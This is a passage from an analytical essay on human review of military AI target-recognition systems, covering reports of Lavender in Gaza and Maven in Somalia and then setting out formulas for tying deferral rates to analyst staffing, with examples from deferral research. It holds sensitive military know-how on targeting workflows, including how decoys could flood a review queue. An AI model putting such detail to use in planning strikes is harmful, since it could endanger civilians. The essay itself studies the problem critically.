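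RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence research institute, suggests three likely reasons for hurried review: automation bias (accepting a machine's answer too readily), pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. Abraham's article has more evidence for pressure than for fatigue. B. said superiors shouted at officers to bring them more targets. Another officer said it was not worth spending staff time on junior militants, and that the army accepted the resulting errors.

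The article's figures are also evidence against fatigue as the main cause. Ninety checks of 20 seconds take half an hour, which would not have exhausted anyone on its own, although the officers surely had other work. If the accounts are right, the review was short because the rules required so little.

A fuller review of the 37,000 names, at an assumed half an hour each, would have taken 18,500 hours, or about a month for 50 analysts working 12-hour days. At 20 seconds each, the names take about 206 hours. An army that wants both speed and careful review has to find enough analysts or propose fewer targets. According to the officers' accounts, the army gave up careful review instead.

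This is also the reverse of alert fatigue, in which people dismiss alerts after seeing many false ones. The officers accepted nearly all of the machine's proposals, after a test in which nine out of ten had been right. Accepting that many is easy to understand when a false alert only wastes a look, but here it could lead to the deaths of a man and his family.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), published with Airwars, compares American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's software arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts.

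| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths was associated with the rise in the number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the higher rate per strike accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The last row compares roughly nine strikes with a little over 30, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

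The rules for strikes had also changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The looser rules therefore covered the last nine months of the "before" period and all of the "after" period. Starting the comparison in March 2017 would separate the two changes better but leave fewer strikes to count.

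Of the other possible causes Shabibi lists, the most relevant to human review is that the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Fewer people may therefore have examined each strike. Shabibi also cites Manson's book on Maven, which reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30% in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10%. Reviewers would have had many errors to correct at that accuracy, but the figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on drone footage from there.

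The Pentagon seldom discloses which strikes involved AI, and nobody has published how many people reviewed Maven's detections in Somalia or how long their reviews took. The study therefore can't establish that the software, or hurried review of its output, caused the rise in civilian deaths.

The vehicle that Maven detected during the 2019 raid on Baghdadi's compound is a more informative example of what people do with a detection. Shabibi reports that most American surveillance was trained on the compound, about 300 metres from the vehicle. The human observers may well have missed the vehicle because their task was to look elsewhere, rather than through a lapse of attention. The software detected it, but someone still had to establish who was inside.

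### Selection and missing measurements

Investigators study these operations because people died, so it is hard to tell from them how much workload matters. Suppose crews are overloaded on 600 of every 1,000 missions, and ten of those 1,000 missions end in disaster, six of them with overloaded crews. Overload would then be equally common in the disasters and in the other 990 missions, but an investigator who saw only the disasters might conclude that it caused most of them.

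Heavy workloads were routine around the time of Uruzgan. Shanker and Richtel describe a lieutenant at an Air Force intelligence centre in Virginia who watched ten screens for 12 hours a day, followed up to 30 chats and listened to a pilot on a headset. If most crews worked like that and few made such a mistake, a busy chat window cannot by itself explain why this crew did. It may still have raised the risk on every mission, but to find out we would have to compare this mission with uneventful ones.

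The necessary comparison is seldom possible because so little was measured. Time-stamped chat and radio records survive from Uruzgan, so an investigator could count the messages the crew received each minute, but that count would not measure how hard people found the work. The only review time for the Israeli officers comes from one man's recollection. The accounts of Nahal Oz give the minute of the last warning, but not how many earlier reports each superior had received or how many of those had come to nothing.

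People also choose their explanations after the event, when careers are at stake. Citing overload blames a system, while the phrase "ignored or downplayed" blames a crew. The officer who spoke of overload at Uruzgan asked for anonymity because the case might still lead to a court martial. The officer's description may be accurate, but it was an explanation given after a disaster and was not based on a measurement of the crew's workload.

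Errors that harm nobody leave even less of a record. The chief screener at Uruzgan told McHale that there had been "a lot of times" when someone called out something that later proved wrong. Nobody has published a count of those mistakes, or of how often someone corrected them before a strike.

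## Setting the deferral rate to match staffing

A unit that uses recognition software has to decide how many doubtful cases the software should hand over, and its analysts have time for only some of them. The argument for tying the deferral rate to staffing has four premises:

1. A team can review only a limited number of cases in an hour.
2. Its workload has to stay below that limit by some margin.
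3. Analysts become less accurate under heavy load, late in a long watch and after many false alerts.
4. A case is worth deferring only if the analyst, in whatever state they are in when they open it, is likely to improve the outcome.

If these premises hold, staffing limits how many cases are worth deferring. Beyond that limit, each extra deferred case adds more delay or error than it removes.

### Objections to the premises

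Review capacity is limited. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023, when it had about 15,000 reviewers and 60 billion posts a month, or four million posts per reviewer. Capacity can still change if analysts hurry, another desk lends people, or a site in another time zone takes part of the queue. A commander can raise it a lot over weeks, but within a single hour analysts can often only hurry, which usually means looking less carefully. A unit should therefore recalculate its capacity whenever its staffing changes.

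The safety margin matters mainly for urgent cases. If every case could wait until the next day, a team could work at almost full load without harm. A team with a mixture of cases could also fill its quiet minutes with non-urgent ones and put them aside when an urgent one arrives. The size of the margin therefore depends on how long urgent cases can wait, and also on the size of the team. Under the standard waiting formula, cases wait an average of 0.9 minutes when six analysts are 80% busy, but only 0.3 minutes when twelve analysts share one queue at the same load.

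The evidence is weakest for the premise that accuracy falls as load rises. No published experiment has measured serving analysts' accuracy at several levels of load. Students' errors in an air traffic task rose gradually with load, and professional controllers kept responding to alerts although nearly half were false. Too little work can also harm attention. No one knows how many more targets an analyst would miss at 95% load than at 80%. Even if accuracy did not fall, limited capacity and the need for a margin would still imply a ceiling on load. A loss of accuracy would lower that ceiling further.

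The last premise is that the analyst must improve the outcome, which designers often assume without checking. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove that deferring a set of cases raises overall accuracy only if reviewers are right more often on those cases than the software is. They tested this on software that used weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon. The software was right on 92.7% of days overall and on about 93% of the days it deferred. Deferral lowered overall accuracy to 91.3% when simulated reviewers were right 90% of the time, and raised it to 93.6% when they were right 95% of the time.

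The deferred days were no harder than average because the rule depended on how bad each outcome would be, as well as on uncertainty. Yu and colleagues assumed that missing a warm day was 100 times as bad, and a false alarm three times as bad, as a review. The rule therefore deferred many days that the software had classified as safe, probably correctly.

When errors have unequal costs, what matters is the expected cost with and without review:

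cost without review = r × cost of that error

cost with review = cost of a review + (1 − a) × [p × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm]

Here r is the chance that the software's answer is wrong, a is the reviewer's accuracy and p is the chance that the case is a target. Suppose the software calls an object harmless but there is a 5% chance that it is a launcher. With the costs from the river study, accepting the software's answer has an expected cost of 5. The expected cost is 1.8 if a rested analyst who is right 90% of the time reviews the object, and 3.4 if a tired analyst who is right 70% of the time reviews it.

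Even the tired analyst seems worth using, until we consider a third option. The software could simply call the object a target, at an expected cost of 2.85. The rested analyst does better than that and the tired one does worse. With these costs, the analyst has to be right at least 76% of the time to be worth consulting. (A false alarm is this cheap only if it wastes someone's time. If it could lead to a strike on a farmer's truck, calling the object a target would be a terrible option.)

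The same thing happened in the river study. The unadjusted software's average loss was about 2.6 a day. Letting the software predict a warm day more readily reduced the loss to 0.596 without any review. The deferral rule that Yu and colleagues designed reduced it only slightly further, to 0.567, although it sent 44% of days to reviewers who never made a mistake. A unit should therefore compare deferral with its software's best performance without review, not with its performance at the default settings.

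A deferral can be worthwhile even when it does not improve the answer. Law or policy may require a person to take responsibility for a decision, and reviewers' answers show where the software goes wrong. These deferrals still take analysts' time, so fewer other cases can be deferred before reaching the ceiling.

### Three hours of review instead of 302

An experiment with wildlife photographs shows that deferral can save a lot of time, but that reviewers may add little. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied software that detects animals in pictures from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Most of the pictures are empty because wind or heat set off the camera. At a deferral rate of 1%, people would review about 1,000 images a month instead of 109,000, which Bondi and colleagues estimate would take at most three hours instead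 of 302.

They did not time anyone. The figure of 302 hours appears to allow ten seconds for every image, but elsewhere they assume that easy images take one second. On that assumption, reviewing everything would take about 33 hours, so deferral would save roughly 90% of the work instead of 99%.

To test how well people judge deferred images, the researchers showed 80 of them to each of 198 online participants. They chose the images so that the software was wrong about exactly half. Participants were right 58% of the time when they knew nothing about the software's decision, and 62% when they knew it had deferred the image. They did no better than chance on images the software got wrong.

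The software was right on about 58% of the images it deferred. If participants had seen the same mixture, they would have been right on about 60%. Deferring all 1,297 images to them would therefore have added about 25 correct answers in a test set of around 150,000. The participants were not experts, and trained analysts might add much more on military images. But the volunteers who originally labelled the Serengeti pictures were right about 96% of the time across the whole collection. A unit that judged its analysts by their record on all images could badly overestimate how well they would do on the deferred ones.

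How the system presents a deferred image also affects reviewers' accuracy. When participants saw the software's prediction but did not know that it had deferred the image, their accuracy on images that the software got wrong fell to 42%. Bondi and colleagues had the best results when they told participants about the deferral and hid the prediction. The researchers do not expect this to hold for every task, so a military unit would need to test it.

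### Calculating the ceiling

The highest deferral rate that a team can sustain is

ceiling = target utilisation × analysts × share of the hour on the queue × cases per analyst-hour ÷ detections per hour

In the running example, six analysts each settle 30 cases an hour and the software makes 600 detections an hour. If the analysts worked at full load without breaks, the ceiling on the deferral rate would be 30%. A target of 80% utilisation lowers it to 24%. If each analyst also spends only 45 minutes of every hour on the queue, to allow for breaks and other duties, the ceiling falls to 0.8 × 6 × 0.75 × 30 ÷ 600 = 18%, or 108 cases an hour. Even at full load during those 45 minutes, the team could settle only 135 cases an hour, so a deferral rate of 24%, or 144 cases an hour, would create a growing backlog.

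The same formula also gives the number of analysts needed for a chosen deferral rate. To defer 30% of detections, the team has to review 180 cases an hour. At 80% utilisation, an analyst with 45 minutes of each hour for the queue can review 18, so the team needs ten analysts on duty instead of six. At 4.3 people per post, the ratio implied by RAND's figures, the team needs about 43 people on the payroll instead of 26.

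In the table, each row adds a condition to the rows above it.

| Condition | Ceiling with six analysts | Analysts on duty to defer 30% | People to fill those posts day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full load, no breaks | 30% | 6 | 26 |
| 80% utilisation | 24% | 8 | 34 |
| 45 minutes an hour on the queue | 18% | 10 | 43 |
| 15 seconds to take in each new scene | 16% | 12 | 52 |
| Twice as many detections | 8% | 23 | 99 |

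A ceiling based on the average number of detections will be too high at the busiest times, when mistakes may matter most. A peak of 1.7 times the average, as on the fastest test flight of the SAIP radar system, would lower the ceiling from 18% to 11%. If analysts specialise, each speciality needs its own ceiling.

The formula is also easy to abuse. Cutting the review time from two minutes to 90 seconds raises the ceiling from 18% to 24% without hiring anyone. At 20 seconds per case, the time one Israeli officer described for checking Lavender's proposals, six analysts could review every detection with time to spare. The formula should therefore use a review time with a known error rate.

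### Choosing cases under a limit

If the software has more doubtful cases than the team can review, it has to choose which to defer. The simplest method is to rank cases by the expected benefit of review, which is the expected loss without review minus the expected loss with it. The system defers the highest-ranked cases until it reaches the team's limit or review no longer has any benefit. Yu and colleagues prove that this is the best use of a fixed number of reviews if the estimates are accurate. They also prove that each further review brings no more benefit than the one before.

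The proof assumes that deferring one case does not change the value of deferring another, which conflicts with the premise that reviewers get worse under load. Suppose analysts are right on 90% of cases when they review 108 an hour but on 88% when they review 126, and the software is right on 80% of the 18 extra cases. Deferring those 18 raises the expected number of errors from 14.4 an hour to 15.1, even though the analysts are more accurate on them than the software, because the analysts also do slightly worse on the original 108. A ranking that scores every case separately would not account for that drop in accuracy.

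Estimating the savings is also difficult. Yu and colleagues combined six kinds of evidence, such as disagreement between models, to predict when their river software was wrong, and this predicted errors slightly better than the software's own confidence did. But a plain confidence threshold led to lower costs (0.416 a day against 0.567) and sent fewer days to review. When the researchers fixed the share of days sent to review, no ranking method was best at every share. The test covered 1,208 days at one place on the river, and the reviewers in these comparisons made no mistakes. A unit might as well start with a confidence threshold and adopt something more elaborate only if it does better on the unit's own imagery.

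Another method, described in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), limits the number of cases each person receives. One model estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each case. A second program then divides a whole batch of cases among the analysts and the software to maximize the expected number of correct answers, weighted by cost, without exceeding anyone's limit. The operator can change the limits for each batch, for example when someone is ill, without retraining the models.

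The researchers tested this method on artificial bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent, with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, but in one of the six scenarios it did no better than assigning cases at random. The test does not show how much to defer, because the researchers gave roughly a tenth of the cases to the software and a tenth to each analyst.

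Limits on a batch do not control the queue, because they do not control when cases arrive. At the 18% ceiling, each of the six analysts could have a limit of 144 cases per eight-hour shift, but most of those cases could arrive in the first two hours. Alves and colleagues also warn that their method may give the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose record would then look worse than a weaker colleague's. They suggest assigning some cases at random so that managers can compare analysts fairly.

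### Rules that respond to the queue

A rule can instead defer fewer cases as the queue grows. In the rule that Lykouris and Weng propose for online posts, the system estimates the harm from deciding a post without review and sends the post to a reviewer only if

β × expected harm per period × lifetime of the post ≥ number of similar posts already waiting

where β sets how much weight harm gets relative to delay. A longer queue means that a post must be more harmful, or more uncertain, to justify a review.

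In a simulation of 500,000 periods, review capacity repeatedly fell from nine reviewers to two, and posts arrived faster than even nine could handle. The total loss under the rule stayed close to that of an idealised benchmark with the same capacity. Five rules that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that was given the arrival rates and the number of reviewers in every period.

A military version of the rule would have to treat time differently. The original rule prioritises harmful posts that will stay online longer, because they do more damage. A missile launcher that will drive away in five minutes is worth reviewing only if an analyst can open the case almost immediately.

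*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, October 2026) describes a related rule. The system defers a case when the expected harm from a machine error exceeds the combined burden of the review and the delay it causes to later cases. It starts with a pessimistic estimate of the software's accuracy at each confidence level and updates that estimate using the expert's completed reviews.

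The tests used three small language models and three sets of questions, made up of maths problems and medical exam questions. Each rule was scored by its extra loss compared with a rule that knew the models' accuracy from the start. In eight of the nine combinations, rules that ignored the queue had 24 to 450 times the extra loss of the best version of the new rule. In the ninth, the model was right about 95% of the time and the queue was almost always empty, so one of the simpler rules was nearly as good.

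Saketos and colleagues also simulated experts who worked at different speeds. When the expert finished a review in every round, 99% of the final answers were correct. When the expert had only a one-in-five chance of finishing in each round, the system deferred less and 77% were correct. The queue averaged less than one question in both cases, so a supervisor who watched only the queue would not have noticed the drop in accuracy.

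Under such a rule, how a case is handled depends on when it arrives. In the earlier half-hour surge, holding the flow of cases to analysts at its usual rate would prevent the backlog, but the software would have to decide 72 doubtful cases that analysts would otherwise have settled late. An enemy could also exploit the rule by setting out cheap decoys to fill the queue and then moving the real launchers. Reserving some review capacity for the most dangerous kinds of target would limit that risk. Both studies assume that reviewers are always right, so neither shows what happens when a long queue makes them careless.

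### FALCON and its simulated fatigue

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, April 2026) describes FALCON, a system that takes reviewers' fatigue into account. FALCON decides whether to defer each case to a person based on the image and how many cases that person has already handled in the session. It learns by trial and error to get as many answers right as possible while keeping the deferral rate within a set range. It can save a person's effort for hard cases and rely more on the software once that person is tired.

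The tired people are simulated. Each one improves during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy after n cases = floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + e^(k(n − m)))

Here m is the number of cases at the middle of the decline and k sets how steep the decline is. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, accuracy peaks at 100% and has a floor of 70%. In a session of 200 images, this simulated person would be right about 98% of the time after 50 cases, 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

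The researchers tested FALCON on photographs of everyday things, pictures labelled by emotion, microscope images of mouse bone and slides of human colon tissue. Averaged over all deferral rates, from deferring nothing to deferring everything, FALCON's accuracy was 0.9 to 3 percentage points higher than the best rival method's. In further tests on the everyday photographs, its lead was five points when the simulated people tired quickly, but only 0.8 points when they hardly tired and all the methods had been trained on that pattern of fatigue.

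These results show that a system can make good use of a fatigue curve if it has the right one, but not that analysts follow such a curve. Experiments on attention have found declines of different shapes, and some participants recovered near the end of a session. In FALCON's simulation, analysts do not recover until the next session, so a ten-minute break has no effect. The simulation also treats every case as equally tiring, whether it takes two seconds or five minutes, and assumes that waiting for a case causes no fatigue.

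Zhang and colleagues also describe a test against real human behaviour, in which they applied a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram reading to simulated reviewers of the colon slides. In the 1997 study, radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best, but no radiologist or pathologist took part in the test. The radiologists' 12-point decline over 100 readings was much gentler than the 25-point fall between the 50th and 100th cases in the simulated example.

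A military unit could use the idea without the curve. It could record each analyst's accuracy on test cases with known answers, and when that accuracy falls, assign the analyst fewer hard cases or bring in a replacement. With only a few test cases per shift, though, the unit would need weeks to learn each analyst's pattern.

### A ceiling does not make the other cases safe

The main objection to setting the deferral rate by staffing is that the share of cases analysts can handle may not match the share that needs human review. Six analysts can handle at most 18% of cases, but the share that needs review depends on how often the software is wrong and how much its errors matter. If a commander lowers the deferral rate from 24% to 18%, the workload becomes manageable, but the software is no more reliable on the 6% of cases that analysts no longer see.

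The need for review can also jump while staffing stays the same. Yu and colleagues moved their river software to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. A safeguard that checked for unfamiliar conditions flagged every day at every station, so the system deferred everything. That was sensible, but it would give the team in the running example 600 cases an hour instead of 108. When the researchers limited reviews to a fixed share, the safeguard lost most of its benefit, and their rule did about as well as an ordinary confidence threshold. A recognition system moved from desert to forest could fail in the same way in the first days of a campaign.

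Supporters of a ceiling can reply that if the software defers 144 cases an hour and analysts can settle only 135, some will go unreviewed under any policy. A ceiling at least lets the unit choose which ones. I find no flaw in that reply, but it justifies the ceiling only as a way to ration review.

In the running example, the software flags 144 cases an hour as uncertain and the team can review 108, which leaves an overflow of 36. If the four real targets among the 144 are spread evenly, one falls in the overflow each hour. The unit can handle the overflow in several ways, and each hides a different kind of error.

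| Treatment of the overflow | Effect in the example | Error that ordinary figures hide |
|---|---|---|
| Let it wait | The queue grows by nine cases an hour even at full load | Correct answers that arrive too late |
| Drop it | 36 cases an hour get no answer | Missed targets that nobody counts |
| Accept the machine's answer | The software decides 36 cases it was unsure about | Wrong answers mixed in with easy automatic ones |
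| Collect less imagery | Detections fall from 600 to 450 an hour | Targets in places that nobody photographed |
| Add staff | Two more posts, or about nine more people | Newcomers' mistakes, and the work they left elsewhere |

Letting cases wait works only if the overload soon ends. After eight hours at full load, about 72 cases would be in the queue, and a new one would wait roughly half an hour. If the unit scores only whether answers are correct, its results could look excellent even if the answers came after the launchers had left.

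Dropping cases keeps the queue short and the analysts fresh, so most measures of the team's performance improve. But an unreported possible target has the same effect as a dismissed one, so the unit should at least record that no one made a decision.

If a unit accepts the machine's answers on deferred cases, every case gets an answer, but many of those answers may be wrong. In the wildlife study by Bondi and colleagues, the software was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. When a unit has only a few deferred cases and many easy ones, errors on the deferred cases barely change average accuracy, so they are easy to miss.

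Some developers train the recognition model and the deferral rule together, which can make this worse because the model concentrates on the cases it will keep. Alves and colleagues consider this approach unsuitable for real use, because the model is weakest on the cases it would have to decide if staff were missing. A unit that expects an overflow should ask for a model trained to answer every case as well as possible.

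Accepting unreviewed answers also stops the system from learning about its errors. In a simulation by Lykouris and Weng, 95% of posts of a certain type were harmful, but one rule never sent them for review and so never learned to remove them. They solved this by reserving a place at the front of the queue for one post of an uncertain type at a time. Saketos and colleagues found a similar problem in a rule that relied on its early estimates. If the software looked reliable in its first few results on a kind of case, the rule stopped deferring those cases and received no further evidence to correct the mistake.

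Collecting less can be the most honest choice if the unit tells commanders which areas it no longer covers. Raising the software's detection threshold also reduces the workload, but it is harder to notice and, like SAIP's filters, loses real targets.

Adding staff is the only option that increases the amount of careful review, but it is also the slowest. Analysts on loan from another desk can help sooner, but they may need more time per case and make more errors until they know the area. Their usual work also goes undone.

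The safest way to handle deferred cases that analysts have no time to review depends on the harm from not acting on them. For strikes, a unit can require a person's approval before any attack, so that unreviewed cases lead to missed targets rather than wrongful deaths. For warning of an incoming attack, doing nothing may be the more dangerous error, so it may be better to pass on the machine's answer, clearly labeled as unchecked.

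Whatever the unit chooses, it can check a random sample of the overflow afterwards. Checking three cases an hour would use less than 3% of the team's 108 hourly reviews. Over 30 days, the sample would total 2,160 cases and include about 60 real targets if one overflow case in 36 contains a target. The unit could then estimate how many targets it misses because of the ceiling, and use the estimate to support a request for more analysts.

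### What a trial with analysts should measure

The tests of all these deferral rules used simulated reviewers. A useful trial would have serving analysts, in their normal teams, review recorded imagery with known answers, so that mistakes harm nobody. The imagery should play at its original pace, including the busiest hours. The teams should work whole shifts at several deferral rates, such as 12%, 18%, 24% and 30%, in random order. At least one rate should be above the calculated ceiling, to test whether performance gets worse there.

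The main result should be the total harm from errors across all detections, including those the software decided and those nobody reviewed. Scoring only the reviewed cases could make a very low deferral rate look best simply because the analysts had plenty of time for each one.

For each case, the researchers should record when it arrived, when an analyst opened it and when the analyst answered. They should also record the length of the queue, the time since the analyst's last break, and the answer the software would have given. With these records they could calculate review times, count late answers, and compare analysts with the software on the same cases. They should schedule breaks at different levels of load so that they can separate the effect of being busy from the effect of going without rest.

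The trial should test different ways of handling overflow, since a team that lets cases wait may perform differently from one that drops them. The researchers should also count how often analysts recheck cases the software has already decided, because this work could use up the margin that the ceiling leaves.

To distinguish reliably between a miss rate of 20% and one of 30%, such a trial would need about 300 targets at each deferral rate, and more if some analysts are much better than others. With four targets an hour in the queue, that would take about 75 hours, or nine to ten shifts, for each rate. Adding more targets per hour would shorten the trial, but people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common, so the trial would underestimate the miss rate on an ordinary watch.
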